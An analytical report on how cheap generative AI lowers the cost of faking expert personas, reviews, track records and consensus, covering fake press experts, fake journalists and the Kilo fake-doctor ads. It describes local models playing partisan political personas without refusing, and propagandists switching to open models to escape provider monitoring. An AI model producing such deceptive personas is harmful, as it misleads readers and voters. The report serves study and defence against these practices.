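# Cheap generative AI and fabricated credibility: fake experts, reviews, track records and consensus

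## Why credibility signals work and what it costs to fake them

A credibility signal is something people rely on instead of checking a claim themselves, such as a credential, a customer review or a record of past results. Most patients don't read the trials behind a treatment, so they look at whether a doctor recommends it. Shoppers can't take headphones apart before buying them, so they read earlier buyers' reviews. Fraudsters faked these signals long before computers, but since late 2022 large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have let anyone produce fluent text in any voice for almost nothing. Between 2024 and 2026, journalists, researchers and regulators found invented experts, machine-written reviews, fake trading results and staged public agreement. How much AI contributed to this depends on how much a fake used to cost and which part of that cost AI removed.

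### What a stranger has to go on

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem of identifying experts to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. An expert's argument rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot judge. Goldman lists five reasons, other than blind trust, that an outsider might have for trusting one expert over another: how they argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests in the answer, and their track records.

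A track record (the published history of someone's forecasts, trades or advice and how they turned out) helps because time makes forecasts checkable. If someone predicts in March that a share will double by June, anybody can check in July. But the record helps only if it is complete and the forecasts really came first. Agreement is worth something only to the extent that the people who agree made up their own minds. Goldman gives the examples of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and of a rumour that reaches a listener from four people who all heard it uncritically. In such cases the extra voices add little or nothing. Synthetic consensus exploits this by using accounts under common control to create the false impression that many independent people agree. Language models are also very good at smooth answers. Goldman allows that quick, smooth answers in a debate may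 hint at mastery, but warns that good coaching produces them too.

The signals fraudsters most often fake online are expert status, reviews, track records and apparent agreement. To fake expert status and agreement, they need personas, which are invented identities, each with a name, biography, picture and writing style.

### The costly-signal argument

A signal is informative only while a fraud finds it harder to produce than an honest person does. The economist Michael Spence worked this out in 1973 for job markets, where any applicant can put more effort into impressing an employer but only the able ones find the effort worth it, because it costs them less. Write *b* for what a person gains by being believed, *c_h* for what the signal costs an honest person and *c_f* for what it costs a fraud. The signal separates the two groups when

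c_h < b < c_f

Honest people send a credibility signal when its benefit, *b*, is greater than their cost of sending it. Frauds don't send it while their own cost, *c_f*, is above *b*, but they will if *c_f* drops below *b*.

A credibility signal can work even when it takes honest people little effort to produce, because a fraud has to fabricate what they already have. Someone who has bought a kettle can review it in two minutes, and a forecaster who has been right for ten years gets a track record just by forecasting.

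A made-up example shows how a signal loses its value when frauds can show it as often as honest people. Suppose 20% of the people offering some kind of advice are frauds. This share is called the base rate, meaning the share of all items examined that are fake. Suppose also that 90% of the honest advisers can show a certain signal, but only 5% of the frauds can. An adviser who shows it is honest with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), or about 99%. If 90% of the frauds can show it too, the probability falls to 80%, the same as with no signal. Frauds can then profit from readers who haven't noticed the change and still act as if the probability were 99%.

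Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how tailored proposals lost their value as a signal on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Using the site's internal data, they had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and compared coding jobs from before the release of ChatGPT with those from after its mass adoption. In the earlier period, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid did, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it correlated with the time workers spent on the application, and that effort predicted whether they would finish the job. In the later period, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no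 longer predicted a finished job. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, more tailoring correlated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier market and simulated hiring without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because everything else they could see about a worker, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. These are simulated effects, and the real market changed in other ways at the same time (the average job drew 63 applications instead of 29). Still, applicants' use of a writing tool was enough to make proposals fail as a signal on Freelancer.com, even if nobody lied.

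### What goes into one working fake

A fake works if its audience sees it and believes it before anyone takes it down. Its cost is a sum:

cost of one working fake = text and images + accounts and identity checks + time spent building a history + distribution + losses to detection

History means the months of ordinary posts, purchases or forecasts that make an account look lived in. Distribution means getting the thing in front of people, through advertising, press contacts or paid-for likes. (A political campaign would want to go on to the cost per persuaded voter, which also depends on whether the message changes any minds.)

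Losses to detection multiply the other costs of faking credibility. If a platform removes a share *r* of fakes before they have any effect, the loss per surviving fake is the sum of the other four terms times r/(1 − r). That adds a quarter to the cost at r = 0.2 and nine times the cost at r = 0.9. In 2019, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers across four big social networks, and four in five of these were still online four weeks later. Legal risk belongs in the same term as detection losses. In the UK, several fake-review practices have been automatically illegal since April 2025, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Google has promised the regulator that it will sanction businesses that benefit from fake reviews.

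Language models cut the text term almost to zero, including the first draft, the translation, a persona's consistent tone over hundreds of posts, and replies to people who argue back, which used to need a person at a keyboard. They also lower *r* slightly. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, points out that investigators have often caught covert campaigns through copied-and-pasted text and the stilted phrasing of non-native writers, and a language model is much less likely to leave such traces.

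Generative AI hardly changes the other terms in the cost of faking credibility. A model can fill six months of an account's history with plausible posts, but the six months still have to pass. It cannot receive a verification text without a real phone, or make a newspaper print a quote.

### What an account costs

Most platforms send a code by text message to a new user's phone, on the assumption that each phone represents a person. Grey-market vendors get around this by keeping thousands of SIM cards or renting virtual numbers in bulk, and receiving the codes on customers' behalf. University of Cambridge researchers track what these vendors charge for the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the index's *Methodology*, a script collects the price and stock for every combination of platform and country from a handful of the biggest vendors, and the researchers take an average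 weighted by stock. They published a year of the data, to July 2025, in *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*.

Verifying one fake account typically costs less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices across countries of $0.08 for an account on Meta's platform, $0.10 on X, $0.12 on Amazon, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. By country, the average is $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. An ordinary legal requirement can therefore accompany a sixtyfold difference in price, which language models will not reduce.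 Personhood credentials, digital proofs that an account belongs to a distinct human being without revealing which one, would affect the same cost.

These list prices cover only phone verification, which does not always succeed. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the numbers were virtual or tied to physical SIMs, because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers.

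The team also found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. On both platforms, a visible phone number shows which country an account comes from. Prices showed no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram, where an account from any country will do. The researchers interpret the increases as demand from influence operations, which are coordinated, covert efforts to change what an audience believes or does. The price data are consistent with that interpretation but cannot identify the buyers.

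### A thousand reviews, priced

AI providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Since 100 English words come to roughly 133 tokens, a seller who wants 1,000 fake reviews of 100 words each would pay for about 133,000 tokens.

| Item | Price | Total for 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Text from GPT-4 at its 2023 list price (Musser) | $0.00006 per token | about $8 |
| Phone checks for 1,000 Amazon accounts (University of Cambridge) | $0.12 each | $120 |
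| The same, if 21% of attempts work and failures cost money | $0.12 per attempt | about $570 |

GPT-4's launch price is a high estimate for a job this easy. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, already cost a thirtieth as much in 2023, which would bring the text to under 30 cents. Even at ten times the GPT-4 price, the text would cost less than the phone checks.

Fake reviews written by people cost far more. In December 2020, an investigator for the British consumer group Which? posed as an Amazon seller. Walsh's *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon marketplace* reports the price list of a German firm called AMZTigers: about £13 for one review, £620 for 50 and £8,000 for 1,000. At the exchange rate of the time, the largest package cost roughly $10,700, or 18 to 84 times the machine-written total above.

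The £8 paid for people with Amazon accounts, not for writing, so AI has not made fake Amazon reviews some 95% cheaper or more. The firm's account manager asked for a minimum of only two sentences per review. Across the trade that Walsh investigated, reviewers first buy the product on Amazon so that the site shows them as verified buyers. They then wait several days before posting, and some of the review sites forbid returns because Amazon watches return rates. If a product sells for £10, 1,000 verified reviews require £10,000 of real orders and 1,000 units of stock given away, less whatever the seller recovers as sale proceeds, and a chatbot reduces none of these costs.

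Prices elsewhere fit this interpretation. On platforms where a reviewer need not have bought anything, Which? found ten glowing Facebook recommendations on sale for about £6.50 from one vendor and £99 from another, and Verdict reports that it paid £108 for 20 Google reviews. Plain social media comments sell for about five euro cents each (€10 for 200). The text of all these products is about equally easy to write, so language models should make the most difference where the text is the only thing anyone checks, and the least where a platform asks for a receipt.

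### Musser's cost model of 2023

Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to estimate the cost of producing text for political propaganda shortly after GPT-4 appeared. The figures are now out of date, but the structure of the estimate is still useful for seeing what has changed.

A human propagandist earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, so one post costs w/L. Musser took both from press reports on Russian troll farms: $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and 5 to 25 posts. Drawing at random from these ranges gives an average of $0.44 a post. In the machine-assisted version a model drafts and a person approves. Let α be how many times faster it is to review a draft than to write a post, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *IC* the computing cost of a draft. The machine saves money when

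(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

At the midpoint of each range, a human-written post costs 36 cents. Generating a draft costs 1 cent and reviewing it costs 6, so if three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs a little over 9 cents. Because computing is such a small part of the cost, generating posts is cheaper than writing them roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, about one usable draft in four is enough to break even.

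Over 10,000 random draws, the break-even point averaged p = 0.25, which was easy to meet even then. The largest saving was about 70% of the cost of writing. For a campaign of ten million posts and a model with 75% usable output, that meant about $3 million (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). The interval is wide because outsiders don't know troll farms' wages and work rates well. In addition, the α range comes from studies of programmers, whose work is very different from writing propaganda.

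Musser then asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by watching how customers use their models and closing abusive accounts. Each closure costs the propagandist perhaps half an hour to two hours of somebody's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a company that catches about 4% of outputs takes away the whole advantage. But anyone can download an open model and run it where no company can see. The propagandist then puts up with monitoring only as long as the penalties cost less than the extra drafts that a slightly worse open model would waste, and once they cost more, switches. The deterrent can never exceed the quality gap between the two models. Over ten million posts, perfect monitoring could cost a propagandist up to about $3.5 million with no open model around, and under $250,000 with one that performs 90% as well. (A separate scenario with a similar gap gives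 an average of $740,000, so the second figure is soft.)

The 70% saving applies only to the cost of producing text, which may be the smaller part of the total. Musser says in a footnote that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

### Personas on an ordinary computer

Labour made up most of Musser's machine-assisted cost because a person still read every draft. The biggest change since 2023 is that this reviewer has become optional. Without the reviewer, the formula puts the midpoint post at 1 cent per draft, or 1.3 cents per usable post if three in four drafts are usable. Open models have also become better and smaller, which further weakens monitoring.

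Olejnik (2025), a researcher at King's College London, tested both changes together in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. The study used four small models that run on ordinary consumer hardware, including the one built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model played eight political personas, from far left to far right. A short template defined each persona's ideology, communication style, tone and stance; a far-right persona, for instance, might be aggressive and sarcastic. The models replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In one condition, the model answered the original post. In the other, it answered the comment that the original poster had picked as the most convincing, so it had to push back against a good argument. This produced 11,520 replies.

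Another copy of one of these models, also running locally, graded the replies. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well style, tone and political stance matched the persona, the models' scores clustered between 4.1 and 4.3. No reply was a refusal. The choice of persona mattered much more than the choice of model. Arguing back made the personas more extreme. The share of far-left and far-right replies that the grader marked as strongly partisan rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The models were bad at keeping to the target length of 300 characters, and at most a quarter of their replies to original posts came within 20% of it.

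The result is good evidence that refusals and hosting are no longer obstacles, but weaker evidence that the replies would fool or persuade anyone. No human read the replies for the study, the grader came from the same family as one of the models that wrote them, and Olejnik did not test persuasion. The replies were also all in English, and each was a one-off, so the study does not show that a persona can stay consistent with its biography over months, which the history term requires.

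Olejnik suggests that these personas could be detected by their consistency, since an account that holds exactly the same stance and rhetoric in every context looks automated. The idea is reasonable, but the study has no human comparison group, and many real people on political forums are monotonous too. Olejnik also didn't post any of the replies, so the experiment needed no accounts.

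## Invented commentators in the British press

Olejnik's personas had no audience, but people who make personas for profit need one. In Britain, many found one by offering newspapers free expert comment. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, began exposing this in April 2025. Its reporter Rob Waugh has since questioned whether some psychologists, gardeners, pest controllers and a former royal cleaner exist. In most of these cases, a company seems to have wanted its website to rank higher in Google searches.

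### From a journalist's request to a search ranking

A journalist writing about car hire, say, needs a quote by the afternoon and posts a request on a service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted, which passes it to companies and public relations (PR) agencies. Someone at an agency pastes the question into a chatbot and sends back the answer under the name of an expert who does not exist. The journalist publishes the quote, names the expert's supposed employer and often links to its website. Google's ranking favours sites that established publications link to, so the link moves the employer, which might be a vape shop or a casino, up the search results.

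Being quoted also gives the persona a press cutting. The next journalist to look up the name finds that a national newspaper has already quoted this person, and may assume that somebody there checked who they were. The second quote is then not independent of the first, just as the people repeating the rumour in Goldman's example are not independent of one another.

Chatbots help most with answering journalists' requests. According to Waugh's *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (2025), ResponseSource handles thousands of requests a day, and only about one response in 20 ends up in a story. Someone who writes by hand therefore produces about 19 unused answers for each one published, but a chatbot can write those 19 with almost no effort. In Waugh's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (2025), the freelance journalist Rosie Taylor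 describes getting three near-identical answers to one request at the same moment, all with the same headshot. A graphic design company and a lighting business were among those that offered her expertise on car hire.

A former employee of Peaches and Screams, a London sex shop, told Waugh that its owners wanted press quotes to build a reputation with Google. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director who gave a conference talk on creating fake authors, said that gambling sites, unlike flower shops, struggle to find real people to put their names to articles. In May 2025 Google changed its guidelines to penalise made-up author profiles. Byrne took this as proof that such profiles affect rankings, despite Google's denials, and expected more marketers to invent people as a result.

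Some companies send journalists expert comment without being asked. MyJobQuote, a website for booking tradespeople, sent one or two press releases a day through Cision, a distribution service that emails thousands of journalists. Waugh (2025), in *Dubious experts deployed by MyJobQuote published more than 600 times*, counted more than 600 published pieces over four years that relied on MyJobQuote's network of at least 15 doubtful experts. One of them, Fiona Jenkins, who claimed a 25-year career as a gardener, appeared 172 times. Waugh found no social media account for Jenkins, no way to book any gardening and no photograph of Jenkins in a garden.

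Another, Robert Collins, appeared 59 times as a pest controller and recommended essential oils for rats. The British Pest Control Association had no record of him and said the oils don't work, so the rats keep breeding while householders try them. MyJobQuote did not reply to Waugh's questions. If the four-year figure is right, the campaign began about a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

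### Barbara Santini and Jessie Chambers

Journalists quoted Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychologist, so often that the name became one of the best known in British mental health coverage. Press Gazette reported on 7 April 2025 that Santini did not exist. The name appeared mainly on profiles connected with a sex-toy website and sellers of CBD, a cannabis extract, and a PR representative working for these businesses had been answering journalists' requests as Santini. When Press Gazette sent questions by WhatsApp, whoever ran the persona threatened to sue for defamation and harassment, but no lawyer had been in touch two months later.

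The former Peaches and Screams employee told Waugh that staff submitted quotes from other experts they knew were fictional, including a Dr Charlotte Cremers, whom Metro had quoted. He was less certain that Santini was fictional. Santini communicated only by email and WhatsApp and was never available for a call or a meeting.

ResponseSource checked the organisations that used it, but not the individual experts they offered. Tom Ritchie, whose company owns the service, said that one persona Press Gazette had raised with it belonged to a customer with genuine businesses and real spokespeople. ResponseSource also can't see the emails between a journalist and a source once they are in direct contact. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, said its journalists trusted databases, agencies and brands to have verified the people they put forward. This left verification to the customer,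 who had a reason not to do it.

Press Gazette exposed another persona, an environment expert named Rebecca Leigh, by emailing to ask for a photograph of Leigh with a hand in front of the face, which was difficult for image generators at the time. Leigh stopped replying. Academized, the essay-writing company behind the profile, said that it guarantees its writers anonymity and forbids them to use AI.

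Global Work and Travel gave the fullest defence of a persona, a prolific travel writer called Jessie Chambers. Press Gazette used detection software that rated Chambers's portrait as AI-generated and most of the blog posts under that name as machine-written. Such software estimates from patterns in a text or picture whether a model produced it, and its estimates are sometimes wrong. The company admitted that Chambers was not real. It called the name "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff's combined experience, said that employees reviewed everything before publication, and changed the biography on its site to make this clearer.

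The travel advice may well have been sound, since the staff of a travel company know something about travel. But journalists quoted Chambers as a real person with a career, and Chambers had no credentials or past advice for an editor to check. The company could have offered a real employee to quote, or given the advice in its own name.

### Counting the fakes

Waugh (2026), in *Named*, listed more than 50 supposed experts who did not seem to exist and had together appeared more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and websites. Waugh left out real people who lacked the knowledge they claimed, and invited brands to object to entries they thought unfair. The list can't give a base rate because it doesn't count the genuine experts quoted in the same publications. It is also concentrated in a few companies, with MyJobQuote and two related companies supplying more than 20 of the personas.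 If the total includes all 600 or so MyJobQuote pieces, that one business accounts for over half of the appearances.

Press Gazette's attempt at a proportion came a month later, with help from NeoMam Studios, a content marketing agency that campaigns against deceptive PR. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, describe how the team searched The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star for phrases such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends". They took the 50 most recent stories from each, published in late 2024 and 2025, and looked for the quoted experts on company websites and LinkedIn. Among the 250 articles they found 24 experts who did not exist, whom they could not trace or whom the article did not name. That is just under 10%. (The 24 is a count of experts, and the accompanying spreadsheet lists 25 articles.)

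The team chose these five titles because Press Gazette had already found that they had published fake or probably AI-generated content. The search phrases are also typical of stories that PR agencies supply. The 10% therefore applies to one kind of article in newspapers with a known problem, and the figure for the British press as a whole is probably much lower.

An expert who can't be traced may still be real, since some gardeners, for example, have no website. Press Gazette later removed one person from its list of questionable experts after the dating site that employed her said that she had 14 years' experience in the business and that the site had not supplied the suspicious photograph.

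NeoMam published a much higher figure from its collaboration with Press Gazette, reporting that 33% of the experts in PR-led tabloid articles were untraceable. Its definition includes real people whose online presence shows no evidence of the expertise they claim, such as a digital marketer posing as a gardening expert. Press Gazette left cases of merely questionable expertise out of its 24. NeoMam's share was highest in home and gardening sections, at 46%, and much lower in finance, at 15%. Unqualified advice is no better for readers when it comes from a real person, so the broader measure is arguably more useful to them, but it is less informative about invented identities.

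### Reporters nobody could find

A persona that gets work as a reporter controls the whole article, not just a quote. Waugh (2026), in *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities*, investigated four apparent freelances, Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind. Together they had written more than 1,000 articles for over 30 outlets, including Forbes and HuffPost, often promoting particular crypto coins. None of the four would verify their identity, and none of the outlets had been able to verify it either.

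Many of the coins had links to MarketAcross, a PR firm for the crypto industry. An old website of Kuznetsov's gave the same address as InboundJunction, a company with the same founders and staff as MarketAcross. Liebkind's portrait seems to have come from a free-to-use photograph that illustrates the word "hipster" on Wikipedia. Liebkind wrote two articles promoting Gladius, a startup that had hired MarketAcross to attract investors. Gladius raised $12.7 million by selling coins, then collapsed, and the investors lost their money.

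Itai Elizur, managing partner of MarketAcross, said that the company employs no journalists and that its staff do not operate the four profiles. He also asked Press Gazette to consider whether its information came from two former employees with whom the company is in litigation. A tip did start the investigation, but anyone can check the address, the pictures and the articles. They are good evidence that the bylines were false and that someone close to the firm's clients benefited, but much weaker evidence about who wrote the articles.

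The headline of Futurism's report on the affair, Harrison Dupré's *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (2026), overstates AI's role. People must have written most of the articles, since Kuznetsov's first dates from 2015 and, when Waugh wrote, Liebkind's most recent was about six years old and Aureliano's about four. A detector did rate Kuznetsov's current portrait as AI-generated. In September 2026, Waugh's *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* raised the same questions about four more crypto writers, two of whom InboundJunction featured in case studies on its website. Hacker Noon and Information Age took down their articles.

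AI was more central to the case of Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance who sold features to Wired and Business Insider in 2025. According to *AI in journalism*, a running record of such incidents (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette could not verify the details of people named in most of the stories. Wired concluded that its article, about couples who marry online, was an AI fabrication. Business Insider later removed 38 essays because of doubts about their authors.

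Wired became suspicious when Blanchard asked for an unusual form of payment. The Mississippi Free Press, an American non-profit, discovered a fake columnist in April 2026 when an invoice arrived in a different name and its editor then found that the writer's social media links were all dead. Writers need a bank account or something similar to be paid, and a chatbot can't supply one. Expert commentators are unpaid, so they never have to send an invoice.

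A long list of published articles can also expose an invented persona. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, doubted a pitch from the freelance writer Victoria Goldiee partly because she claimed to have written for publications in so many different places. He contacted people from Goldiee's earlier articles, who said they had never spoken to her. The Guardian and three other publications removed her work.

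Some publishers have invented their own reporters. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, an Australian-run company that bought established websites, published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. The company admitted in 2026 that the bylines did not identify real people and that some of the credentials were false.

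### Deadlines or AI

Alex Cassidy, NeoMam's managing director, argues that the press was easy to exploit with or without AI. He says journalists on unrealistic deadlines have a reason not to check whether an expert is real, so "the fastest PR wins, not necessarily the most credible." Waugh says in NeoMam's report that he first thought fake experts were an AI problem, but now puts much of the blame on newsrooms that expect ten stories a day from junior staff and run whatever arrives.

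The dates support them, since the crypto bylines and probably the first MyJobQuote releases came before ChatGPT, and so does the failure of some well-resourced newsrooms. The Times interviewed Anne Simmons, a supposed former royal cleaner who appeared in dozens of stories in 2025, and later withdrew the piece. Press Gazette's *Times journalists urged to make basic checks after two humiliating hoaxes* reports that an associate editor told staff they should have tried much harder to speak to the people concerned.

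The request services saw a rise in volume that deadlines don't explain. Shelby Bridges of Qwoted dates the rapid growth in spam to November 2022. Jelena Skene, co-founder of a smaller service called Pressflow, says AI use there became prolific in the second quarter of 2025. That October, a colleague's link to Pressflow on X brought 37 sign-ups within a couple of hours, and Skene's team rejected 25 as doubtful. More pitches also leave journalists less time to check each one, so AI makes the deadline problem worse.

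Neither Press Gazette nor NeoMam measured deadlines or compared hurried newsrooms with unhurried ones, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgment. NeoMam also competes with agencies that use fakes. Still, Cassidy is right that the missing check was usually easy to make. A reporter who insisted on phoning Santini, for example, would not have got a quote.

### What newsrooms and agencies changed

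The Sun, Reach, Yahoo News and the BBC began by deleting articles, and Cision took down dozens of MyJobQuote releases. Deletion doesn't help people who have already read the advice, but it does remove the link the client was paying for.

Reach has gone furthest in restricting its sources. In September 2025 it told Press Gazette that it would use a much smaller list of approved experts, and by February 2026 it had a directory of trusted PR agencies and was considering blocking all email from some others. Its content chief, David Higgerson, said that well-established agencies had recently sent it fake quotes. Approving an agency therefore doesn't ensure that its experts exist, a problem ResponseSource also had. The two British PR trade bodies wrote to journalists' organisations in January 2026, and Press Gazette reports that they want reporters to look up PR people in their public registers.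 These registers can help reporters identify a rogue agency, but they don't cover the experts it offers.

Yahoo News now makes its writers fill in a form with LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee, according to Ponsford (2026) in *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards*. That will stop the crudest fakes, though Byrne says the best ones already have convincing LinkedIn pages. Taylor now phones any expert she doesn't know. Calls make it much harder to run fake personas in bulk, but they can't show that the person on the line is telling the truth. In June 2025 The Telegraph withdrew an interview with a man who had said he was a rich banker struggling with school fees and had deceived its reporter about his identity.

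Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Qwoted finds more than 15 violations a day and turns away 50 would-be clients. Its staff look for accounts that pitch too often or on too many subjects, such as that of Dan Brown, from a London cleaning company, who offered comments on both human resources and gym clothes. Qwoted also gave its users a tool for detecting AI text, but restricted it for people pitching because some were rewriting their answers until the tool scored them as 100% human.

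In September 2026 Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, a paid checking tool built with the software company Flip-Pay. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, cites a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, in which 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. The figure helps to sell the tool, and Ponsford doesn't say how Press Gazette chose the respondents.

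Eight days after the launch, and some 17 months after the Santini story, Press Gazette reported on "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and expert in residence for a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. News outlets including Forbes and Glamour had quoted Nicolaou more than 30 times in recent months. Vice had asked for advice on what colour to paint a wall to calm a dog. Qwoted had also carried the profile, and removed it once the details turned out to be false.

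## Invented doctors in health advertising

The invented commentators needed a journalist to reach readers, but advertisers can show invented doctors to readers directly by buying ads on Facebook or Instagram, where no editor checks that the doctors exist. On 1 December 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and six partner newsrooms reported on a network that sold health apps and supplements this way. They traced it to Kilo grupė, a business group in Vilnius, Lithuania. The partners were Le Monde, the German broadcaster NDR, the Lithuanian news site 15min, the fact-checkers Facta in Italy and Maldita.es in Spain, and Buried Signals in Switzerland.

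### From a pencil drawing to a diet app

Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, traces one advert to the product. The advert had a pencil sketch of a stomach and the headline "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits". It promised weight loss and cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed it more than 76,000 times in the EU in 2025.

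People who clicked on it landed on a website called Health Insider, at an article about melting menopausal fat by flipping a "cortisol switch". The byline was Alexandra Pierce, MD. The article quoted an endocrinologist, Dr Andrew Hart, and a neurologist, Dr Julia Mitchell. Everyone in it recommended Beyond Body, a real paid diet app that Hart described as "a nutritionist in your pocket". None of the named specialists was a cardiologist, and Silverman found that the doctors do not exist.

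The article's headline began "Gynecologist and Neurologist Agree", and a reader who doubted Harris would find three more doctors saying the same thing one click later. Agreement among experts is one of Goldman's five reasons for trusting them, but here it was not evidence because the same marketing operation had supplied all the experts.

According to Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026), the apps also sold customers "personalised" plans that were in fact identical. Antipov's summary on the Russian site SecurityLab, *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (2026), adds that some of the apps asked about illnesses, allergies and pregnancy, but that changing the answers did not change the programme.

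### How the newsrooms traced the adverts

The partners analysed more than 30,000 Meta adverts and hundreds of articles on websites linked to Kilo. They also obtained corporate records, tested apps, and interviewed customers, experts and former employees. Separate companies sell many of the products, so an advert for Beyond Body doesn't lead straight to Kilo. The team traced these products to Kilo through company registers, the services' terms of use and the developer details published in app stores (Fontana, 2026, *Falsi medici, profitti reali*).

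They found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts, and more than 90 Facebook pages that ran adverts featuring fake doctors, scientists and influencers. Meta showed the sampled adverts more than 400 million times in the EU between June 2025 and June 2026. The partners' total of 443 million includes some earlier adverts, since Maldita.es dates the sample from October 2024.

These are counts of showings, and one person may account for dozens. The number of adverts is an even worse guide to how many people saw them. Spain had about 22,600 of the adverts, 69% of the sample, but only some 68 million showings, 15% of the total. Italy had almost 90 million showings. Fewer than a third of the adverts that ran in Spain were in Spanish.

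Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports that eight in ten of the adverts it sampled led to websites that looked like health news outlets and often cited fake doctors. Seven Kilo-linked pages alone ran at least 135,669 adverts, over four times as many as the team analysed. It is uncertain whether the same proportion holds for the adverts outside the sample.

### What AI made

The clearest evidence of AI is in the pictures. More than 3,000 of the sampled adverts quoted Dr Elizabeth Hartman, an endocrinologist who does not exist, and they gave her at least 40 different faces. Indicator says that many of the photographs were AI-generated, stock images or impossible to verify, but it doesn't say how many were AI-generated.

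Silverman reports that some of the companies also advertised with the names and pictures of real doctors who had not agreed to it. *Dentro la disinformazione medica della galassia Kilo* (2026), a shorter account by Facta in Corriere del Ticino, describes the same mix of invented and borrowed identities. The advertising also included scores of inauthentic customer reviews and Reddit posts, which, again, either a person or a chatbot could have written.

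Some of the support came from actual studies. There was research on Pulsetto, a device that stimulates the vagus nerve and is supposed to reduce anxiety, but the researcher Aivaras Vilutis told 15min that the samples were small and there was no control group, so the studies can't show whether it works. An article on another of the network's sites, Health Horizon, claimed that scientists were amazed at how InnerFlo, a sound therapy app, calmed the desire to drink within 15 minutes, but the studies it cited don't support that.

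AI was useful to this business but probably not essential. A marketing department could have filled 70 profiles from a stock photo library, and Kilo was already advertising heavily before ChatGPT could have made much difference. In *New year, new scam*, an article for the American watchdog Media Matters published only six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Little (2023) named Kilo Group as TikTok's largest weight-loss advertiser and accused it of promising unrealistic results.

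In December 2026, Guardian journalist Rebecca Seal tested how much it costs to produce this kind of advertising. Antipov reports that she built an online supplement shop and 12 virtual characters to advertise it in one working day, for less than £100 and with no special technical skills. She never opened the shop.

Showing the adverts costs far more than making the pictures. Indicator estimates that the sampled adverts cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, based on their reach. They were shown 443 million times, which works out to $10 to $17 per thousand showings. At that rate, the "Cardiologist Warns" advert would have cost about $800 to $1,300 to show. Seal's whole cast of characters cost about as much as 10,000 showings. Cheap pictures make it easier to give one doctor 40 faces and see which sells best, though the investigators don't say this is why Hartman had so many.

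### The €404 million

Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025, up 73% on the year before, and spent €221.5 million on marketing. Not all of that revenue can be credited to the fake doctors, because the group had 37 subsidiaries at the end of 2025 and its accounts cover products and advertising well beyond the sample.

Indicator estimates that the sampled adverts account for about 2 or 3% of a year's marketing budget. If they brought in revenue at the group's average rate, about €1.80 for each euro of marketing, they would account for a similarly small share of sales. The share due to fake doctors is almost certainly higher, because the sample covers only part of the advertising and the estimate depends on European data, while former employees said that the company's main market was the US. One of them told Silverman that monthly spending on Facebook advertising alone was between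 €1.5 million and €2.5 million for some products. The true share is somewhere between a few per cent and all of sales, and nobody outside the company can say where.

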